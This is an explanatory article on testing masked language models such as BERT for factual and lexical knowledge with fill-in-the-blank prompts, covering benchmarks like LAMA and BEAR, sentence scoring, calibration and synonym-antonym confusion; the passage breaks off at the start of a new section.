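# Testing what masked language models know about facts, synonyms and antonyms with fill-in-the-blank prompts

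## Masked language models and the fill-in-the-blank test

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to restore hidden words in a text from the words on both sides of the gap. Engineers mostly use these models for tasks like sorting reviews or finding names, but the training also lets them fill in blanks that test facts and word meanings. A model that ranks "France" first for "Paris is the capital of ___" seems to have learned some geography, and one that ranks "cold" first for "Hot is the opposite of ___" seems to have learned something about word meaning. These tests are easy to write and quick to run, but their results can easily lead people to overestimate or underestimate what a model has learned.

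The best-known masked language model is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). RoBERTa has the same architecture but about ten times the training text. ALBERT saves memory by reusing one set of weights in every layer, and ModernBERT is a 2024 redesign. Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA learn the same task at a larger scale and write text by filling in blanks over many steps. Most of the evidence comes from the small, older models. BERT has 110 or 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while Llama 3, a next-word predictor that Jurafsky and Martin use for comparison in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), has 405 billion. BERT's errors are therefore no guide to those of today's large chat models.

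### A reading test for people

Wilson L. Taylor introduced the fill-in-the-blank test in 1953, long before masked language models, to measure how readable a text is. He named it "cloze" after "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' word for the mind's habit of completing an unfinished shape. In the standard version, the tester takes a passage of about 300 words, deletes every fifth, seventh or twelfth word, and counts how many of the originals people can restore (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026, *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*). Teachers soon began using the test to grade readers instead of texts.

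Some old disputes about fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, tests apply almost unchanged to masked language models. One is whether to accept only the original word or any word that fits. Accepting only the original is less work, but it marks down good answers. Another is what the score measures. The psychologist John Carroll argued in 1971 that people could earn cloze scores even on meaningless material if the grammatical cues were there. Most later experiments found that scores also depend on context beyond the sentence, but Špetla and Foltýnek still list the question of what a correct restoration measures as the field's first priority. They also report broad agreement that people restore frequent words more easily than rare ones, and something similar appears inside BERT.

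Language model researchers call factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of ___" cloze prompts, but strictly speaking they are sentence-completion questions rather than cloze tests in Taylor's sense. Taylor distinguished the mechanical deletion of words from the ordinary sentence-completion exam, where the examiner picks the blank to check one particular piece of information (passage reproduced by Matuschak in *Taylor, W. L. (1953). “Cloze Procedure”*).

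### How the training works

Before a model processes a sentence, a program splits it into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking less common ones into fragments. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. "Birds" is one token, but "flightless" becomes "flight" plus a fragment for "less". Each blank holds one token, so a prompt with one blank cannot have "flightless" as its answer.

Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the token positions at random for prediction. They replaced the token with a special mask token at 80% of those positions and with a random token at 10%, and left it unchanged at the remaining 10%. If "hairy" is chosen in their example "my dog is hairy", the input is usually "my dog is ___", sometimes "my dog is apple", and sometimes the original sentence. The model has to predict "hairy" in every case. They used this mixture because the mask token never occurs in ordinary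 text, so a model that did useful processing only at masked positions would handle normal sentences poorly.

For each chosen position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the original token, so it is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. Training then adjusts all the parameters to reduce the loss. BERT was trained this way with about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. No one gave it a list of capitals, so if the model ranks "France" high after "Paris is the capital of", it does so because that helped it restore hidden words during training.

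LLaDA differs from BERT in how much text is hidden during training. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, explain that a new masking rate between 0 and 1 is drawn for each text and every token is hidden with that probability, so the model trains on both nearly complete and nearly empty sentences. To test a fact, they mask the answer and leave the rest visible, as with BERT.

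### From sentence to answer

Given the prompt "Paris is the capital of ___", the encoder, which is the main body of the model, starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, combined with information about the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and in each layer every position can draw on every other, to its left and right. The output at the blank is a vector h, with 768 numbers in the smaller BERT, and the sentence affects the answer only through h.

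The prediction head turns h into an answer. Put in slightly simplified notation, the formula that Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, give for BERT is:

z = LN(GELU(hW + a))

s(w) = z · e(w) + b(w)

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), summed over all words v in the vocabulary

The first line is a single hidden layer. W is a square matrix of learned weights and a is a learned vector. GELU is a fixed function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. LN, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned factor, and adds a learned vector, β. The output z has the same length as h.

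In the second line, each vocabulary word w has a vector e(w) and a bias b(w), which is a single number. The word's score s(w) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of z and e(w), plus b(w). The model also uses the vectors e(w) to represent words at the input, so the head has few parameters of its own. The third line is the softmax function, which makes all the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1.

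The example uses invented numbers. The vocabulary has four words, the vectors have three entries, and a hidden layer has turned h into z = (2, −1, 1).

| Word w | e(w) | z · e(w) | b(w) | s(w) | exp(s(w)) | p(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1.5, −0.5, 1.0) | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 109.9 | 73.3% |
| Italy | (1.0, −0.5, 0.5) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 24.5 | 16.4% |
| fashion | (0.5, 0.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 5.4% |
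| the | (0.2, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 4.9% |

The model gives "France" the highest probability, 0.733. If this were a training sentence, the penalty would be −ln(0.733), about 0.31, if the original word was "France", and 1.81 if it was "Italy".

In the last row, "the" gets three quarters of its score from its bias, which is the same in every sentence. If z were all zeros, so that the sentence contributed nothing, "the" would come first with a probability of about 56%. The real head also adds β whatever the input, so each word's score in every blank includes a fixed amount, β · e(w) + b(w).

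Kobayashi and colleagues measured the effect of these fixed terms. They averaged BERT's predictions over masked positions in 5,000 passages and compared the average with how often each word occurs in the training text. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For the smaller BERT, it was 0.20 with the head intact, 0.23 without the word biases b(w), and 0.39 without β, so most of the bias towards frequent words comes from β. The vectors to which the head adds β are almost at right angles to it, which suggests that the preference for common words comes from the head and not from the encoder's output. As a result, the model can rank a common but wrong word first even when h holds some information about the right one.

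### Asking for facts and for word relations

A zero-shot test uses the pretrained weights without any training on the task. The usual alternative was to attach a new classifier to the encoder and train it on examples. Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) point out in *oLMpics* that if the classifier does well, it is hard to tell whether the encoder already held the information or the classifier learned the task from the examples. A cloze prompt avoids this problem because it repeats the pretraining task and uses the existing prediction head, so there are no new parameters to train. For questions whose answers run to several tokens, Talmor and colleagues had to add a different head, whose weights start out untrained, so a zero-shot score there would be meaningless. The zero-shot test takes a few lines of code, and Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation page shows how to run it with a ready-made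 "fill-mask" function.

To test facts this way, the tester starts with triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Databases such as Wikidata store millions of them. The tester writes one template per relation, such as "X was born in ___", and replaces X with one subject after another. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), whose LAMA benchmark set the pattern for the field, uses a generous working definition in which a model knows a fact if it successfully predicts the hidden object. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) attributes part of the disagreement over what these models know to each study using its own standard for knowing.

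Synonymy (sameness or near-sameness of meaning, as between "fast" and "rapid") and antonymy (oppositeness, as between "fast" and "slow") can be written in the same form, as in (hot, antonym, cold). They are harder to test than capitals. "Fast means the same as ___" has several good answers, so the old dispute over exact scoring applies here too. And "hot" and "cold" both fit "The water was ___", so a model that learns from context may give a word and its opposite similar scores. Talmor and colleagues avoided the problem of several good answers by showing both words and hiding a word that depends on the relation between them. In "He was ___ fast, he was very slow", the correct answer is "not"; with "rapid" in place of "slow", it is "very".

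### What a success and a failure are worth

Talmor and colleagues conclude that a model has a skill if it performs well zero-shot, but they don't conclude that it lacks the skill if it fails, because the wording of the prompt may be at fault. For the same reason, Petroni and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on what a model knows.

A wrong answer to a fill-in-the-blank prompt doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. For some relations, Petroni and colleagues found templates that worked better than the ones they had chosen. Their printed examples also include errors that are hard to attribute to missing knowledge. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the larger BERT ranked "dogs" first and the expected "dog" third, which the test counts as an error.

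Success on a fill-in-the-blank prompt doesn't always show that a model has the general ability the prompt seems to test. The best evidence for this comes from experiments by Talmor and colleagues. They gave RoBERTa-large sentences of the form "A 21 year old person is ___ than me in age", followed by the speaker's age, and compared the probabilities of "younger" and "older". With no training on the task, the model was right 98% of the time. Accuracy was still 76% when they changed the sentence to "A person born in 1980 is ___ than me in age", where the larger number means the younger person. But it fell to 12% when they put numbers that look like ages into the birth-year sentence.

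Guessing would have given 50%, so a score of 12% means that the model was applying a rule with some consistency, but one that was wrong for the sentence. With numbers in the range of human ages, it paired the smaller number with "younger", regardless of the surrounding words. That rule also explains the 98%. It does not explain the result with birth years in the age sentence, where the model answered "older" every time, perhaps because, as Talmor and colleagues suggest, it slightly favours that word in neutral contexts. The first result on its own would have supported the claim that the model reads and compares ages, but the later results remove that support. Together, the results show only that the model can order numbers in a familiar range and attach a fitting word.

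A correct answer is evidence of knowledge only if the tester has ruled out simpler ways of getting it. Factual prompts allow many of these. A model may give the most common answer for the relation regardless of the subject, or guess from the subject's name. Safavi and Koutra cite several studies in which BERT relied on such shallow cues. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may only have learned which subjects and objects appear near each other. But if the two words appeared together in sentences stating the fact, that association differs little from a memory of the fact, and a score alone can't distinguish the two.

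Wording is harder to rule out, because there is always another phrasing to try. Talmor and colleagues tried several for each task and kept the one with the highest average zero-shot accuracy across their models. This guards against a bad prompt, but it also makes the reported scores the best of several attempts. Guo and colleagues offer a reason why phrasing should matter so much, at least in masked diffusion models. In LLaDA-8B, the first layer copies the wording of the relation into the subject's vectors, and the next few layers use that mixture to look up the fact. Two phrasings of the same question therefore start the lookup from different vectors, so the model can retrieve a fact with one phrasing and fail with the other.

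## Building and scoring a test of factual knowledge

To build a test like LAMA, the tester chooses facts, writes templates, decides which words count as possible answers, and turns the model's predictions into a score. Each decision leaves out some facts or makes others easy to guess, and testers who decide differently can get very different scores from the same model.

### Choosing facts and writing templates

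Petroni and colleagues took their facts from four sources. The largest, T-REx, pairs Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences. They sampled up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, 34,039 in all. Google-RE supplied 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, supplied 11,458 facts such as "Ravens can fly". They also rewrote by hand 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

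Random sampling from a database picks up many obscure entries. In the T-REx relation between places and continents, the correct answer is "Antarctica" for 72% of the items because the sample includes so many small islands near the Antarctic coast, such as Umber Island (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024, *BEAR*). Few texts outside an encyclopedia mention such places, so Wiland and colleagues suspect that LAMA favours models trained on Wikipedia.

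Petroni and colleagues used a single template per relation for T-REx and Google-RE. This takes little work, but it makes the score for a whole relation depend on one wording. Wiland and colleagues found that BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when they replaced "The capital of ... is ..." with a template containing "has its governmental seat in". Far too few governments sit outside the official capital to explain the drop, and Llama 2 showed no such drop.

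### One token per answer

Petroni and colleagues kept only facts whose answer is a single token. Allowing longer answers would have meant choosing a search method, a length correction and other settings, each of which would have affected the score.

Requiring each answer to be a single token excludes many names. Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 member countries of the United Nations and found that the case-sensitive version of BERT splits 32% of them into several tokens, and RoBERTa 88%. "Togo" is one token in the lower-case version of BERT and two in the case-sensitive version. To compare several models, a tester can use only answers that are a single token in all of them, which shortens the list further. Petroni and colleagues used the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their models shared.

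Estimates differ on how much of a test must be dropped to fit RoBERTa's vocabulary. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, dropped about 15% of LAMA and warned readers not to compare RoBERTa's scores directly with BERT's. Wiland and colleagues put the loss at 63% of T-REx, averaged over relations, and at 90% for capitals. The gap may arise because RoBERTa's tokenizer treats a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it, so the loss depends on how the tester looks the word up.

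### Ranking the vocabulary

P@1, or precision at one, is the share of prompts for which the model ranks the correct word first in the shared vocabulary. Petroni and colleagues computed it for each relation and then averaged the results, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

When the model can answer with any word in its vocabulary, it gets no help from a list of options, but it also loses points for good answers that differ from the answer key. For "Gordon Scholes is a member of the ___ political party", BERT-large ranked "Labour" first, but the key has "Labor". For "A pond is for ___", it ranked "swimming" first, but the key has "fish".

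Some relations also have several correct answers. Petroni and colleagues say they removed the other correct answers in their data before ranking, but Wiland and colleagues describe LAMA as marking "Denmark" wrong for "Germany shares a border with ___" when the key has "Poland". Whichever description is right, removal can only help with answers that the database lists, so it doesn't help with spelling variants or synonyms.

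### What BERT scored

Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with a majority baseline, which answers every prompt for a relation with that relation's most frequent correct answer. They also compared it with systems that find answers in text. For Google-RE and T-REx, they used a relation extractor, a program that pulls triples out of sentences. They gave it sentences known to state the facts and helped it match the names. For SQuAD, they used DrQA, which searches Wikipedia for an answer. The table gives P@1 in percent.

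| Facts | Number | Majority baseline | Text-reading system | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |
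| SQuAD | 305 | – | 37.5 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

BERT-large drew attention by scoring 32.3% on T-REx, nearly as good as the relation extractor, without being trained for the task. The score looks weaker next to the majority baseline, which got 22.0% by giving the same answer for every subject in a relation. On many-to-many relations, such as shared borders, BERT-large beat this baseline by only about two points. The strongest evidence of knowledge comes from the one-to-one relations, such as capitals, where the baseline scored almost nothing and BERT-large got three quarters right, but there are only two of these relations, with 937 facts between them.

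P@1 also doesn't count near misses. On T-REx, BERT-large ranked the correct word among its top ten for around 60% of the facts and among its top hundred for 80%.

Making every answer equally common, as the WIKI-UNI version of LAMA does, keeps a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but the model can still guess the answer from the subject's name.

### Names that give the answer away

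*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) examines BERT-base's answers for the native languages of French-speaking actors. The model gave French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. These are all reasonable guesses from the names, but LAMA counts the one for Marais as a known fact because it happens to be right.

They built LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") by deleting items of this kind with two filters. A string filter removed every item whose answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". These made up 12% of all items and 81% of those about manufacturers. A second filter covered items about people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages. For Jean Marais, they gave BERT the prompt "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", repeated it with "Marais", and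 deleted the item if "French" was among the top three answers to either prompt. This filter removed 58% of the items about native languages.

On Google-RE and T-REx combined, BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% with the string filter and to 20.2% with both filters. BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

Deleting easy items lowers any model's score, so the drop alone doesn't prove that BERT was guessing from names. Poerner and colleagues got better evidence from a variant of BERT they built for the same paper. It had no access to the spelling of the subject's name, because they replaced the name with a single vector for that person or thing, learned from Wikipedia's text and links. The variant scored 29.1% on the original items and 28.2% on LAMA-UHN, so the deleted items were much easier only for a model that could use the name.

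The filter for people's names deletes the item about Jean Marais even if the model could also answer it without guessing from the name. BERT-base's 20.2% is therefore its score on facts that are hard to guess from a name, rather than its original score minus correct guesses from names.

### One statement for each candidate

LAMA-UHN keeps LAMA's single-token answers and open vocabulary, but Wiland and colleagues dropped both when they built BEAR. Each question in BEAR comes with a candidate set, a fixed list of possible answers. The tester puts each candidate into the template to make a full statement, and the candidate whose statement scores highest is the model's answer. In their illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, ahead of the same sentence with Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) and Buenos Aires (−9.8). The method allows answers of any length and also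 works for causal language models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, which predict each token from the ones before it.

BEAR has 7,731 facts in 60 relations, and a larger version has 40,916. Within each relation, every candidate is the correct answer equally often, so always giving the same answer scores no better than chance, which is 4.7% overall. Wiland and colleagues left out relations that change quickly, such as where a person lives, and relations for which Wikidata often lists only some of the correct answers. They also required entries to have at least 10,000 Wikipedia page views, which excluded the Antarctic islands. Each relation has three templates, and the reported score is the average over them.

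They also compared strings to remove subjects whose names resemble the answer. This is like Poerner and colleagues' string filter, but they don't describe anything like the filter for people's names. A model can presumably still score higher on BEAR by predicting an Italian birthplace for someone with an Italian name.

### Scoring a sentence with a masked model

For a causal model, the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A masked model doesn't provide such a total. Salazar and colleagues' *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) used a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood, to choose among the candidate outputs of speech recognition and translation systems. The tester masks one token, leaves the rest of the sentence visible, and records the log probability that the model gives to the original token. After repeating this for every token, the tester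 adds up the results:

PLL(S) = Σ log P(sₜ | S with sₜ masked), summed over all tokens sₜ in the sentence S

The model predicts each token from all the others, so the total isn't the log probability of the sentence. It is only useful for comparing sentences.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this formula gives words of several tokens scores that are far too high. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". Even if the word is unexpected in the sentence, "so" is easy to predict when "uven" and "ir" are visible. In their main test set, sentences with more tokens tended to get higher scores, although a longer sentence should normally be less probable. They instead mask the later tokens of the same word along with the token being predicted, and BEAR uses this version.

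This example uses invented numbers and natural logarithms. The question is which city is the capital of Kenya, and the candidates are Nairobi, Cairo and Kampala. Suppose the tokenizer keeps Nairobi and Cairo whole and splits Kampala into "Kam" and "pala". To keep the table short, the words that don't matter here have the same scores in all three statements.

| Token being predicted | "... is Nairobi." | "... is Cairo." | "... is Kampala." |
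|---|---|---|---|
| "The", "capital", "of", "is" and the full stop, added up | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| "Kenya" | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| First token of the answer | −1.6 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| Second token of the answer | – | – | −0.1 |
| Pseudo-log-likelihood | −3.0 | −4.8 | −5.5 |

Nairobi wins because of the row for "Kenya". When that word is masked, "The capital of ___ is Cairo" suggests Egypt, so "Kenya" gets a low probability. If the tester counted only the answer's tokens, Cairo would win with −1.4 against −1.6 for Nairobi. The original formula would leave "pala" visible while the model predicts "Kam", which might then score −0.2 instead of −3.0. That would raise Kampala's total to −2.7, and Kampala would win.

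The scoring method also affects results on real data. Wiland and colleagues found that accuracy on BEAR dropped significantly when they scored only the answer's tokens. Accuracy also tended to be lower when they averaged the token scores instead of adding them, because averaging favours long answers whose later tokens are easy to predict.

Scoring full statements is slow. A question with 23 candidates and eight-token statements takes 184 predictions, while LAMA takes one. Using a candidate set also doesn't entirely remove the problem of synonyms. Kauf and Ivanova warn that a word such as "computer" gets a lower score because "laptop" would also fit, so a candidate with a common synonym is at a disadvantage even if the synonym isn't on the list.

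### What a correct answer on BEAR reflects

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small causal models on the same text from English Wikipedia and counted how many sentences contained both the subject and the object of each BEAR fact. The models were right 79% to 89% of the time on facts with about a thousand or more such sentences, and 26% to 33% of the time on the rest. Larger models did better on the rarer facts but not consistently on the common ones, so the rarer facts account for most of the differences between models on BEAR.

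Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to these results. On that curve, accuracy is about 12%, well above chance, for facts whose subject and object never appeared in the same sentence. Possible reasons are that their matching method missed some mentions and that a model can guess from related facts.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by removing facts from the training text. They trained a GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and identified the BEAR facts it had learned. Then they trained a second model on the same text without the sentences that mention both the subject and the object of one of those facts. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one of the two. Among the 3,221 facts whose subject and object are mentioned together at least ten times in the full text, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

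By these figures, the first model got about 660 of the facts right. The second model got 261 of those wrong and about 400 right, even though the filter had removed every sentence it could find that linked the two names. The filter can miss unusual forms of a name and facts stated across two sentences, but a correct answer on BEAR is still weak evidence that the model learned the fact from a sentence stating it.

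The second model also got about 160 facts right that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to competition between candidate answers. Once the sentences about Warsaw were removed, for example, Warsaw was no longer a strong wrong answer for other countries, so the model could choose Prague for the Czech Republic. A model's answer to one question therefore depends partly on what it has learned about the other candidates.

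They also scored more strictly than Wiland and colleagues, counting a fact as learned only if the model got it right with all three templates. The original GPT-2 scored 7.1% this way, compared with 13.5% when Wiland and colleagues averaged over templates. Nearly half of the higher score came from facts that the model got right with some wordings and wrong with others.

### Hard and random candidates

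The choice of wrong candidates matters as much as the scoring. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested this with 500 facts of their own and causal models trained on English and then on Persian. Each question had one correct answer and four wrong ones. In the random version, the wrong answers came from other answers for the same relation. In the hard version, they were close to the right answer. For a capital, they included the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. For an Iranian's birthplace, they included other Iranian cities.

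Their main model had seen no Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of the test facts. With random candidates, it was right 67.4% of the time in English and 42.4% in Persian. With hard candidates, it was right 51.6% and 32.4% of the time. The drops of 15.8 and 10 points are roughly what the model gained from knowing the right region or type of answer without knowing the fact.

The hard candidates also reversed one of the conclusions. To find out which facts carry over from English to Persian, Oji and colleagues took the facts that the model got right in English and measured its accuracy on them in Persian. With random candidates, facts about Persian subjects seemed to carry over better than general facts, at 55.2% against 48.7%. With hard candidates they did worse, at 25.0% against 41.5%. A Persian name helps the model pick out an Iranian city when the other options are foreign, but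 not when they are all Iranian. However, the 25.0% is based on only about 24 facts, because with hard candidates the model got just 21.1% of the 114 facts about Persian subjects right in English.

BEAR takes its candidates from all the answers for a relation, so they are more like the candidates in the random version than those in the hard one, though BEAR uses many more. To test whether a model has the exact fact, a tester should add a set of close alternatives and report both scores.

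### Confidence, and masked models against causal ones

A candidate set also lets researchers check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The softmax function turns the candidates' scores into probabilities, and the top candidate's probability serves as the model's confidence. In the Kenya example, the scores −3.0, −4.8 and −5.5 become 80%, 13% and 7%. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

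Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, measured this on BEAR for 21 causal and 8 masked models. They sorted each model's answers by confidence, divided them into 20 equal groups, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The table shows this calibration error for some of the models, where 0 is perfect. For the last column, they used five templates. They added up the confidence from the templates that led to the chosen answer and divided by five, so disagreement between templates lowers the confidence.

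| Model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy | Error, one template | Error, five templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | masked | 109 million | 18.1% | 0.454 | 0.218 |
| BERT-large | masked | 335 million | 19.3% | 0.452 | 0.198 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 355 million | 21.1% | 0.441 | 0.144 |
| ModernBERT-large | masked | 335 million | 22.0% | 0.400 | 0.116 |
| OPT-350m | causal | 350 million | 19.0% | 0.265 | 0.098 |
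| Qwen3.5-0.8B | causal | 800 million | 21.6% | 0.247 | 0.083 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | causal | 1 billion | 37.6% | 0.170 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | causal | 8 billion | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.048 |

Most of the models were overconfident, and the masked ones were the worst. BERT-base was right 18% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.454, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 63%. The masked models' lower accuracy doesn't fully explain their larger errors, because Qwen3.5-0.8B, a causal model, has almost the same accuracy as ModernBERT-large, a masked one, but a much smaller calibration error.

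Kissling and colleagues think the main cause of the overconfidence is the scoring method, since masked models don't learn to assign a probability to a whole sentence. In the Kenya example, the link between "Kenya" and "Nairobi" raises the score twice, once when the model predicts "Nairobi" and again when it predicts "Kenya". This widens the gap between the candidates and could explain the overconfidence. If so, the overconfidence comes more from the pseudo-log-likelihood than from the model. Whatever the cause, a tester shouldn't read these percentages as the chance that the answer is correct. Using several templates helps a great deal. So does replacing the top candidate's probability with its lead over the runner-up, which lowers BERT-base's error from 0.454 to 0.295.

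The number of candidates also affects calibration. When Kissling and colleagues added wrong answers to a short list, BERT-base's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so its calibration error grew. The error levelled off at around 15 to 20 candidates, so a test with four or five candidates is a poor measure of calibration.

Masked models are about as accurate as causal models of similar size, and sometimes more accurate. BERT-base scores 18.1%, compared with 12.8% for the smallest GPT-2, which has more parameters. Wiland and colleagues suggest that models may learn facts better by using the text on both sides of a gap, but the training text may explain the whole advantage. BERT's training text included Wikipedia and GPT-2's didn't, and BEAR's facts come from Wikidata and favour subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. When Christoph and colleagues trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on Wikipedia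 alone, it scored 30.4%, compared with 19.0% for the original model of that size and 22.0% for ModernBERT-large.

Newer masked models do little better on this test than older ones. ModernBERT-large is less than one point ahead of RoBERTa-large, which is five years older, and ModernBERT-base is behind BERT-base. Causal models with seven or eight billion parameters score above 60%, but the largest masked model that Kissling and colleagues tested has only 561 million parameters, so their results can't separate the effect of the training method from that of size.

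## Testing synonyms and antonyms

A model that confuses synonyms with antonyms gives the opposite of the right answer. This is a worse mistake than giving Cairo as the capital of Kenya, since Cairo is at least an African capital. Models can easily learn this confusion from their training text. Researchers have tested for it in two ways. Some hide the related word, as in "hot is the opposite of ___", and others hide a word that links the two, as in "It was ___ hot, it was really cold". Their conclusions seem to conflict. One group finds that masked language models lack knowledge of antonyms, and another finds that antonymy is the relation these models know best.

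### Why the two relations look alike

Masked language models learn what words mean from the words around them. This works because words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis and trace to Zellig Harris (1954). But opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar contexts, which *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes as a core difficulty for this way of learning meaning. In *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022) give the example of a child cuddling a teddy bear, a context that fits "boy" as well as "girl".

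Training BERT's prediction head gives similar vectors to words that appear in the same contexts. A word's score is z · e(w) + b(w), where z comes from the sentence, e(w) is the word's vector and b(w) is its bias. Suppose the training text contains both "The water was hot" and "The water was cold". With the last word hidden, the two sentences are identical, so z is the same for both. Training raises the score of "hot" in one case and of "cold" in the other, partly by moving each word's vector towards z. After many such sentences, e(hot) and e(cold) point in similar directions. BERT also uses these vectors at the input, so the encoder starts with similar vectors for the two words.

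The usual measure of this similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), antonyms can look as similar as true synonyms by this measure. The paper also cites later work that found the same problem in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

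Some contexts do distinguish opposites. "The water was ___, so she added ice" favours "hot" over "cold", and a model trained on enough sentences like this can learn the difference. Synonyms aren't fully interchangeable either, since people say "fast food" and not "rapid food". The text therefore contains evidence about which words are synonyms and which are antonyms, but that evidence is weaker than the evidence that the words belong to the same topic.

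Antonyms also often appear together. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) mention phrases such as "ascent and descent" and "day or night", and suspect that other relations produce fewer of them. A model trained on many such phrases will give "night" a higher probability near "day", whatever the rest of the sentence means. This makes antonyms easy for the model to produce, even though shared contexts make them hard to tell from synonyms.

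People don't seem to have the same trouble. In a 1984 experiment that Cao and colleagues describe, Chaffin and Clark asked people to sort 31 word pairs by how the words were related. Contrasts, including antonyms, were the easiest to tell apart from the other groups.

### Hiding the related word

In *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?* (2019), Kwon, Kang and colleagues tested BERT with synonym and antonym pairs from ConceptNet, which also supplied part of LAMA. They used one template for each relation, "X and ___ are same" and "X and ___ are opposite". The test had 28,379 synonym prompts and 3,932 antonym prompts, and every answer was a single token.

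They then put the same subjects into both templates and compared the answers. A model that distinguished between the templates should have given different answers every time, because a word's synonym can hardly also be its antonym. BERT-base ranked the same word first in both templates for 61.2% of the subjects, and BERT-large for 58.3%. The overlap was higher among the top hundred words, nearly 70% of which were the same.

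Overlap alone doesn't show whether the model tends to predict synonyms or antonyms, so Kwon and colleagues also graded its answers to the synonym template against the antonym answer key, and vice versa. The table gives both these scores and the ordinary ones as hits@10, which reflects how often the listed answers appear among the model's ten highest-ranked words.

| Model | Template | Synonyms in the top ten | Antonyms in the top ten |
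|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | "X and ___ are same" | 33.1% | 31.2% |
| BERT-base | "X and ___ are opposite" | 26.3% | 32.4% |
| BERT-large | "X and ___ are same" | 34.7% | 40.2% |
| BERT-large | "X and ___ are opposite" | 25.0% | 40.7% |

Changing "same" to "opposite" in the prompt lowered the score for synonyms by about 7 points in BERT-base and 10 in BERT-large, but hardly changed the score for antonyms. BERT-large was about as likely to predict "cold" for "hot" with "same" in the prompt as with "opposite". The ordinary and cross-graded scores may not cover exactly the same subjects, so differences of a point or so mean little.

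The template probably contributes to this. Both versions begin with "X and ___", a kind of phrase in which antonyms appear together. A model that mostly completed that phrase and made little use of the last word would produce the pattern in the table.

### Copied words

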